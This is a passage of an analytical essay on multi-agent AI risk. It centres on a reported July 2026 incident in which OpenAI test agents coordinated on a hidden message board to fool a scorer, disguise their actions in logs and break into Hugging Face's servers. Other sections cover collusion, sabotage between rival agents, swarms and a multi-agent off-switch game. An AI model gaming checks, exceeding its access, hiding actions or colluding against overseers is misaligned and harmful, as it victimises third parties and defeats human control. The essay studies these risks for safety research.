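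They call the risk "real but currently limited", and their evidence supports this. But more capable models aren't reliably safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action-based ideas as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them at all.

### Luck in small groups, bias in large ones

An idea can also take over by chance. Biologists call this drift when it happens to genes, and *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) calls the equivalent among AI agents memetic drift. In the paper's experiment, agents running GPT-4o repeatedly chose either "Dog" or "Cat" as a name for the same thing, with no reward for agreeing. Each agent saw only what others had said to it. The winning name varied between runs in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

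In his model, one agent speaks at a time and the listener moves its own preference a fraction α of the way towards what it heard. Suppose that speakers also have a slight bias, h, towards one of two names. If they say one name at a time and start with no other preference, the chance that the favoured name wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

If α is 0.2 and h is 0.01, an undecided agent says the favoured name 50.25% of the time. That name then wins in about 60% of groups of eight, 77% of groups of 24 and practically all groups of 800. Chance variation in the agents' choices can outweigh the bias in a small group, but it largely cancels out in a large one, so the bias determines which name wins.

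A tester who examined one agent, or a few small groups, could easily miss a bias this small. Reliably distinguishing 50.25% from 50% would take well over 100,000 answers from a single agent. In this model, agreement is also poor evidence that a group has reasoned its way to an answer, because eight agents that all say "Dog" may agree only because of how they happened to start, and 800 that all say "Cat" may share a bias unrelated to the merits of either name. Tanaka's agents had no facts to discuss, though, so drift may matter less when agents can check which answer is right.

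### Influence that is hard to see

A warning helps an agent that can recognise an idea as an attempt to influence it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a bias can also spread without anyone stating it. They gave the first of six agents a hidden preference for a particular animal, and the agents then talked in a chain. Although the messages never named the animal, the later agents chose it more often than they otherwise would have. The effect weakened with each step but was still noticeable at the end. Similar conversations without the hidden preference also shifted the agents' answers, though less, so the researchers had to compare the two.

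In a second test, biasing one agent could make others less truthful. These experiments used small models from 2024. A hidden signal's effect differs from model to model, so a population of identical copies would be more vulnerable than a mixed one.

Agents can also pick up unsafe behaviour from work another agent left unfinished. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on 20 tasks. On the normal versions, the systems did something prohibited 0% to 5% of the time. When they took over a task in which the previous agent had already begun to break the rules, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, depending on the system. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers openly asked for the same harmful result.

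Wu and colleagues propose that a group could get out of control much as an epidemic starts. One agent breaks the rules by accident, others continue what it began, and the behaviour spreads if this happens faster than agents correct themselves or people isolate them. Even if only one agent in 10,000 starts breaking the rules each day, a population of 10,000 would have about one new case daily. Their tests support only the step in which agents continue what another began, since the researchers themselves used a modified model to write the unsafe beginnings and gave them to the agents. They did not observe the behaviour spreading from one agent to a second and then to a third.

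## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, prohibited behaviour spread through a large population of agents without any researcher planting it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tests and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

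Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on August 26. OpenAI's technical account covers the whole affair. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, focuses on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

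### A test that some agents could not pass

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well its models can hack, so it ran it without the safeguards built into its public products. OpenAI tried to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with each other.

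Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no access to the flag. OpenAI identified 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

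About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a request for help to an attack

Agents had been leaving each other notes for two months. On May 12, during training, an agent that could not get a file left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking others to upload the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. In early July, their heavy use of the service brought it down. OpenAI replaced the service on July 6, which wiped the notes, and restarted its tests the next day.

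Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the new service. It asked them for help by writing a message as a folder name, and called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

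This looks like correlated error. Nearly all the agents ran the same model and relied on the same paper, so they were badly placed to correct each other. They were better at correcting mistakes that new evidence could expose. For example, when one agent predicted the next wave of restarts on the agents' computers, others soon pointed out that it had not happened.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had login details for the site, where it hoped to find records of other agents' attempts at a similar test. The next day another agent found login details on the internet and posted them. Early on July 11 the same agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. More than 90% of the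 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part.

That afternoon an agent began running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's count, agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the workers (separate processing units) behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process ended their runs, but they could not find out which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

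### Names, assignments and vetoes

On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent that OpenAI had given the same task and a much larger budget. The successor became the most prominent coordinator on the board. It split the work on the scorer into several projects, chose agents to lead them and sent hundreds of assignments.

This coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* called the agent the "new boss", which overstates its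 position, because about nine in ten assignments came from elsewhere.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or a project, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to use it, because the team had agreed that only the owner would make changes. The agent looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

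Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead. Some ignored holds altogether, and agents accused each other of recklessly changing shared work.

A few conventions spread by imitation. The board's main list soon became too long to read comfortably, so on July 9 an agent created a mailbox for its own messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently independently, and this time its correspondents set up mailboxes too. Another agent found one of these later mailboxes and made its own copy, which eventually held 124 entries. Şahin had expected any channel that reaches a whole group to stop working as the group grows. These agents ran into that problem and found a partial remedy within a day or so.

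On July 13 an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the main coordinator often appointed recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that expected to fail anyway because they were "poisoned", the agents' term for having already seen a flag they were not supposed to have.

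One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent agreed at the end of its written reasoning, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. An earlier volunteer tried to force its own computer to restart and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

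Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part ("peers doing it"). One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the others on the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Agents on the board could therefore restrain each other as well as draw each other in, but they also took the place of human supervisors. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

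### What the group could do that one agent could not

The clearest example of something the agents could do only as a group was learning about the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer. Submitting ended the agent's run, so an agent working alone could not have learned anything from what happened next. With the board, an agent could leave behind a program that would report to the others after its own run ended. Most attempts failed or produced false alarms. Eventually, with technical help from about half a dozen others, one agent's program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

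Wijk and colleagues list several other milestones that they think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. None of these milestones achieved the agents' goals.

| Project | What the group managed | What it never managed by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer | Part of the command that starts it | A general way to fool it |
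| Replacing impossible test programs | Solvable versions, placed in OpenAI's internal storage | Getting the test to use them |
| Altering the record of their work | Disguising some actions as they happened | Removing earlier entries |
| Studying computer restarts | Automatic logs of when they occurred | Causing one on purpose, as far as anyone can tell |

Nobody gave a single agent the same projects and a comparable budget, so the comparison between the group and a single agent is a judgement, except for the experiments that needed one agent to act and another to read the result. Wijk and colleagues also say they cannot tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

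The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of a group ability than its scale suggests. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to an instance of its research model, and in METR's account one agent found both the login details and the first way into the servers. The group made the attack faster and broader, because hundreds of agents could use a method once it was on the board, and they divided the next steps into what they called lanes. But the agents had started the attack mainly to learn about the scorer, and they learned little about it.

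### How much the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one, succeeding for all but one or two. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity, so they are unlikely to have missed a major part of how the agents organised themselves there.

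The investigators are less sure what it all meant. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The GPT-5.6 Sol agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this may have made the group under investigation look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

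OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had requested, but it chose the dates, removed some details as trade secrets and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions and report that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

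The basic figures are therefore fairly reliable, while counts of what agents wanted or intended are much less so.

### A swarm with coordinators

The board worked by stigmergy, since PHASEONE10841 did not need to know who else was there to influence later agents with a message. Many agents joined a project simply because others were already working on it, much as ants follow a trail other ants have used. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of new messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

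In other respects the group was unlike an ant colony. It had coordinators, and a few agents influenced the work of hundreds, but no single agent controlled the whole group. An ant responds to scent with one of a few behaviours, whereas these agents could read a proposal, object to it and suggest a new rule. They also sent at least 24,000 messages to particular agents.

The agents recruited each other but did not copy themselves, so their population could grow only while OpenAI kept launching new ones. The board gained members quickly when OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, and when a large fraction of the agents stopped on July 12, nothing replaced them. PHASEONE10841's successor inherited its notes, but OpenAI had started that agent too.

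### Newport's objection to talk of plotting

The computer scientist Cal Newport thought much of the public reaction was misguided. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he objected to descriptions of secret civilisations and devious plans. He described an agent as a fairly simple program that runs a language model in a loop. The model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer, since studies have found that models sometimes invent plausible explanations. Models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction about rogue AI, and may imitate its language when a prompt says they are AI systems. He concluded that using selected quotations to suggest a single sentient being with malicious intent "borders on research malpractice".

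On September 1, after reading METR's report more closely, Newport corrected his explanation of the swarm. He wrote that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent agents at once, and that they may have had few helper agents or none. He had first explained the swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one agent hands parts of its job to helpers to keep its own prompt from getting too long, as many commercial coding agents do. In the correction, he also noted that the model had reportedly been tuned for cooperation, which might make the messages between agents "somewhat expected".

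His warning about the quotations is sound, and it weakens any claim about what the agents felt or wanted. It does much less to weaken the evidence that they organised themselves, which rests mainly on what they did. They exchanged files, carried out assignments and obeyed vetoes, and none of this has to be inferred from their reasoning. As a reader of Newport's post argued, it can also be useful to describe agents as having beliefs and goals, because this leads to testable predictions. If the agents had not "believed" that the scorer would inspect their work, they would presumably have submitted the flags they already had.

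The word "plotting" is misleading about whom the agents were trying to deceive. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to fool the automatic scorer and get around automatic security checks, but found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people. The clearest exceptions were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

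### What the model had learned in training

Another reader of Newport's post asked why anyone should call the collaboration emergent when OpenAI had designed the model to collaborate. OpenAI supports this premise in its report, writing that the research model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities".

OpenAI teaches its leading models to collaborate through a tool that lets one agent start a few subagents, give them parts of its task and collect the results. The agents running ExploitGym were supposed to work on independent tasks, and they were not using that tool when they met on the board.

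However, training had also rewarded behaviour closer to what happened in July. OpenAI found rare cases in the model's training in which agents improvised their own channels when the collaboration tool was switched off, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Agents also probed off-limits infrastructure more as training went on, because doing so sometimes earned them a reward.

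Before July, the agents were already willing to look for others, share what they found and keep going, and they may also have been willing to take orders. One researcher told the investigators that training to work with other agents could explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigators did not test this.

A reader who disagreed with the objection replied that delegating to subagents is different from what developed on the board, where hundreds of agents with separate tasks and no manager divided the work among themselves. This is a good reply, because OpenAI did not choose the coordinators, write the rules about vetoes or decide that Hugging Face was a target. Training, like the ants' inherited response to scent, can explain why each agent was inclined to cooperate without having specified the organisation that resulted.

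The organisation was therefore emergent by the definition used for ants and flocks, because it arose from interactions and a single agent cannot have a division of labour or a veto rule. It is a clearer case of emergence than the agents that rebuilt pandoc, which had instructions to announce and merge their work. But it is not evidence that any large collection of agents would organise itself like this. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched ever joined the board, and nobody has repeated the episode with a model that had not learned to collaborate. Nobody has measured synergy on the board either, so the organisation has not yet passed the test that Riedl and Rosas proposed.

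### Collective identity or mutual benefit

It is harder to explain why agents helped others to their own disadvantage. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that some agents' use of the word "swarm" for the group may have influenced them. The essay draws on research by Douglas and colleagues, who found that a language model can identify with different things, such as its weights or a single conversation. They also found that this identity can shift during a conversation and that it affects what the model does. An agent that read messages addressed to a swarm might begin to treat itself as a member, defer to the group and write similar messages. These would then push other agents in the same direction, which would be another case of positive feedback.

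A reader of the essay offered a simpler explanation, that agents help others because the others might help them in return. The author replied that the two explanations are compatible and that the quotations available at the time supported both. One agent had noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the group might find a general method if somebody had more time.

METR's report, which drew on more evidence, suggests that the agents cooperated more out of common interest than through explicit exchange. The investigators' analysis agents examined the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, which could have helped every agent with an impossible task. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping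 peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. They found only a few explicit trades, and did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

Common interest does not fully explain the sacrifices. Suppose that an agent has a 2% chance of completing its task, and that giving this up would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would complete about three more tasks on average, but an agent concerned only with its own result would refuse, since it would not be around to be repaid. Kinship helps to explain such sacrifices in ants. For these agents, plausible explanations are identification with the group and a habit of cooperating learned in training.

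The identity hypothesis has the least evidence so far, since it rests on a handful of quotations and other agents wrote of "peers" or "the collective". The essay suggests that researchers with the full transcripts could test it by checking whether agents' language became more collective over time, and whether the agents that used such language deferred more to the group. The hypothesis would look much weaker if agents began making sacrifices before they adopted the language.

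### Notes left for strangers in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case involving a model from another company. The institute ran a hacking test 122 times in July with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

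The institute was testing the agents separately, but one left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS, an agent also wrote rules asking the others to be careful with their shared usage limit and to post any solutions they found.

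This was stigmergy on a very small scale, with no sign of the coordinators or large projects that appeared at OpenAI, but it suggests that leaving notes for unknown colleagues isn't unique to OpenAI's research model. However, both cases involved persistent agents working on very hard hacking tasks with the usual safeguards switched off. In some of the British runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents took the people they contacted to be part of a fictional exercise.

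## Whether a group can be dangerous when its members are not

The July attack is weak evidence that harmless agents can form a dangerous group, because many of the agents were already misbehaving. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Better evidence would be a group that goes wrong even though each member behaves well alone. Theorists have proved that this can happen, and some experiments have come close to producing such a group.

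### Consistent voters, inconsistent group

A group can lack a good property that every member has. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release a program. They agree to release it only if it works (P) and is secure (Q), and they vote.

| | Does it work? (P) | Is it secure? (Q) | Is it both? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
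| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. The group's decision depends on which questions it votes on. If the agents vote on P and Q separately and draw the conclusion from the results, they release the program, although two of the three think they should not. Someone who had asked each agent privately would have expected the group to refuse.

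The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a better voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. They considered rules that accept any consistent views the members hold, count all members equally, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. No such rule always gives complete and consistent answers. A group can avoid this result by giving up one of the conditions, for example by letting a single member decide.

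The dilemma arises only when members disagree, so it would never occur among copies of a model that all gave the same answers. It also concerns consistency, which matters less for safety than whether people can stop a group.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) showed in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each of its members is.

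They built on a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised for one agent. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The action has the same value for the agent and the person, but the agent does not know that value. Suppose it thinks the action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits and the person always decides correctly, it gains 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth 5 on average. The agent waits because the person knows the action's value.

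Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from acting or switching off. Real people make mistakes, so in their model the person approves an action of value u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where β (beta) measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1, the person approves an action that loses 1 about 27% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about the value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. An agent stops waiting if it is too sure of itself or thinks the person makes too many mistakes. When σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

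An agent in a group is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others had switched off. The definition for the group itself uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent would do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, no agent would prefer acting or switching off to waiting.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. The table lists each agent's estimates, with agent 1's first.

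| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same is true of agent 2. But if both campaigns are still possible, an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own. The only equilibrium is for both agents to launch without asking the manager, even though, by their own estimates, both would do better if both waited.

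The agents want the same thing as the manager and as each other. They disagree only about which campaign is good.

The problem does not depend on the difference between waiting and launching being as small as 0.01. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1 cares only about the difference its own campaign would make. It expects this to be 0.38, and by the same formula it would wait only if the figure were 0.16 or less. Applying the formula to both agents shows that launching together is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much.

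Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the values of the agents' actions simply add up, because the other agents' actions then make no difference to an agent's choice. Small departures from simple addition can stop corrigibility from carrying over. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects to gain 0.4 from its own campaign expects 0.55 once the other has launched, which is over the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining values.

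The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never do worse than launching. The model has only two agents, which know each other's beliefs but cannot talk. Agents that could talk might agree to wait. The model proves that testing each agent on its own cannot guarantee that people will be able to stop them as a group. Nobody has established how often real agents would fail in this way.

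Mistrust alone can cause the failure. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human guidance and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. With these payoffs, a system does better by acting if it estimates that the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

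### Harmless actions that add up

Agents can cause harm together without any strategy or common goal. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Twenty-two programs could send 2.4 million requests in an hour, a job that would take one of them about 22 hours. The queue could fail even though each agent was only trying to get its own jobs done. Correlated error made the result worse because the agents all arrived at the same bad solution. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on rules might help, depending on the model and its instructions.

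A habit that is safe in one agent can cause trouble when many agents share it. A supervisor who can check 100 requests a day can properly oversee ten agents that each ask for permission ten times a day. With 1,000 such agents, the supervisor would have to ignore 99% of the requests or approve them without looking. Reid and colleagues include this among their concerns, describing it as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

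### Price-fixing and sabotage

Agents that respond to each other's choices can do harm that you could not predict by adding up what each would do alone. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such markets, sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost, which is good for buyers.

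When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic considers this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers that had undercut each other down to cost would also have identical prices, and Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were.

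Price-fixing is a group harm because a seller cannot do it alone. Whether AI agents do it seems to depend on their training. Anderson reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to protect itself from exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses. This stopped when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

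In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model goals that could not all be met. Each copy had to rewrite a program on a shared computer in a different language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and retaliated. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. How the conflict ended depended on the model:

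- With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended when one agent locked the others out, or did not end at all.
- With Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most runs were over within two hours.
- With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. But the figure for Mythos 5 covers only how each run ended, so it overstates how peaceful the agents were. Agents running Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview often locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent writing in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

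An agent working alone would have had nobody to sabotage, so an ordinary test would probably have shown only that it was a competent programmer. But each agent was willing to sabotage a rival, and a tester could discover this by giving one agent a simulated rival. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents behave differently around other agents more strongly than the claim that harmless agents become harmful only by combining.

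### Swarms that people direct

Someone can also use a group to do harm even if each member's part looks innocent. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anderson describes how the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave these to other Claude agents. Claude's safeguards might have stopped an agent that could see the whole plan, but Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the separate tasks formed an attack.

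Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, apply this concern to political influence. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to people's responses as they happen,
- need little human supervision, and
- can work on several platforms.

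Such a swarm could make an opinion look popular in many communities at once. People often treat agreement among strangers who seem independent as evidence, but a thousand accounts run by one operator represent only one opinion. Detection software has usually looked for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so a swarm that varied its wording and posting times would be harder to spot. A moderator who checked posts one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them.

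According to Schroeder and colleagues, a swarm could also harass a journalist with thousands of personal attacks that look spontaneous, or fill the web with false articles so that future AI models learn from them. They think a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already does the second, because it duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit.

The article, published in *Science*, warns of possible harms but reports no experiment. It says the routes to harm it describes depend on how platforms and governments respond. Its historical example is a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the cost and speed limits of campaigns run by people. That would let a swarm reach more people, but persuading them might still be difficult.

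In both cases, the dangerous goal belongs to people. But Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that a swarm could develop its own norms and abandon the limits its operators set, as the populations in the letter game abandoned a convention. Andrea Baronchelli worked on both studies.

### When a group has a goal of its own

A group has collective agency if it makes sense to describe it as having goals and acting on them as a unit. A honeybee swarm looking for a nest is a good candidate. Very few scouts compare sites, but the swarm usually chooses the better one, so describing the swarm as looking for a good home predicts its choice better than any fact about a single bee. The agents in Anthropic's job queue are a poor candidate because nothing they did together served a purpose.

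In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Anderson quotes, Lewis Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Researchers can test whether a group has a new capability by comparing it with one agent that has the same resources. To show that it has a new goal, they would have to find the group pursuing something that its members do not pursue for reasons of their own. The evidence would be stronger if the group kept pursuing that goal after its members had changed, and found another way when blocked.

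The OpenAI agents meet part of this standard. Their projects outlasted individual runs, and when one approach failed, they tried others. But the agents shared the problem of getting past the scorer, and that explains most of what the group did without assuming the group had a goal of its own, though it explains the agents' sacrifices less well.

Anderson thinks what went wrong can be described in two ways. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm may itself be an agent that was less aligned than its members. He cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. That finding fits either description. Researchers could try to tell which is right by removing an agent from the group, with its memory intact, and testing it again. If it still misbehaved, the agent itself would have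 changed, but if it behaved well, the cause would more likely be how the group worked.

List and Pettit's dilemma gives a more philosophical reason to treat some groups as agents. A group must sometimes overrule most of its members to keep its decisions consistent, as when the three agents release a program that two of them would hold back. Its decisions then follow from its earlier commitments, and nobody can predict them by counting its members' preferences.

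### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of misaligned agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they come from. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

The way a group forms affects who joins it. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. Suppose 900 agents have modest goals and 100 have ambitious ones, and 5% of the modest agents and 60% of the ambitious ones look for help. If those who looked for help formed a group, it would have 45 modest members and 60 ambitious ones, although only a tenth of the population is ambitious.

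The July agents did look for each other after getting stuck, as Anderson expects. But they got stuck because OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, not because their goals were too ambitious. Anderson replies that as models improve, the agents that get stuck will increasingly be the ones with ambitious goals. That is plausible if developers stop giving agents impossible tasks, since even a very capable agent would get stuck on those.

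Drift would happen inside the group. An agent that picks up a more ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others to it, so that goal should spread. Anderson calls this part more speculative and gives the main evidence against it himself. Although the swarm's methods became more extreme, from asking for a file to attacking a company, it never moved beyond the unambitious goal of passing its tests. Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments do not support drift either, since a call for AI rights became less political as agents passed it on.

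OpenAI wiped the first message board, and agents later built another. If companies keep removing such groups of agents, selection will favor the groups that are best at hiding and starting again. Anderson concludes that the surviving groups will also be more ambitious, but this does not follow, because a group could be very persistent about something as small as a test score. He argues more convincingly that accounts of the incident will probably end up in the training data for future models, which could make those models more likely to form swarms, though he does not expect a large effect.

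The argument gives reasons to watch for growing ambition but little evidence of it. Anderson also worries that something in an environment many instances share, such as a company's code, could make them all misbehave at once, even if they had not become more ambitious. They could do so without pursuing a hidden goal from one task to the next, yet companies often argue that their models are safe because they show no sign of such a goal.

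### How close July came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment. Speaking for herself, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known to researchers six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was describing how far AI behaviour had moved, not giving a takeover a 50% chance. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked together for days to deceive a scorer.

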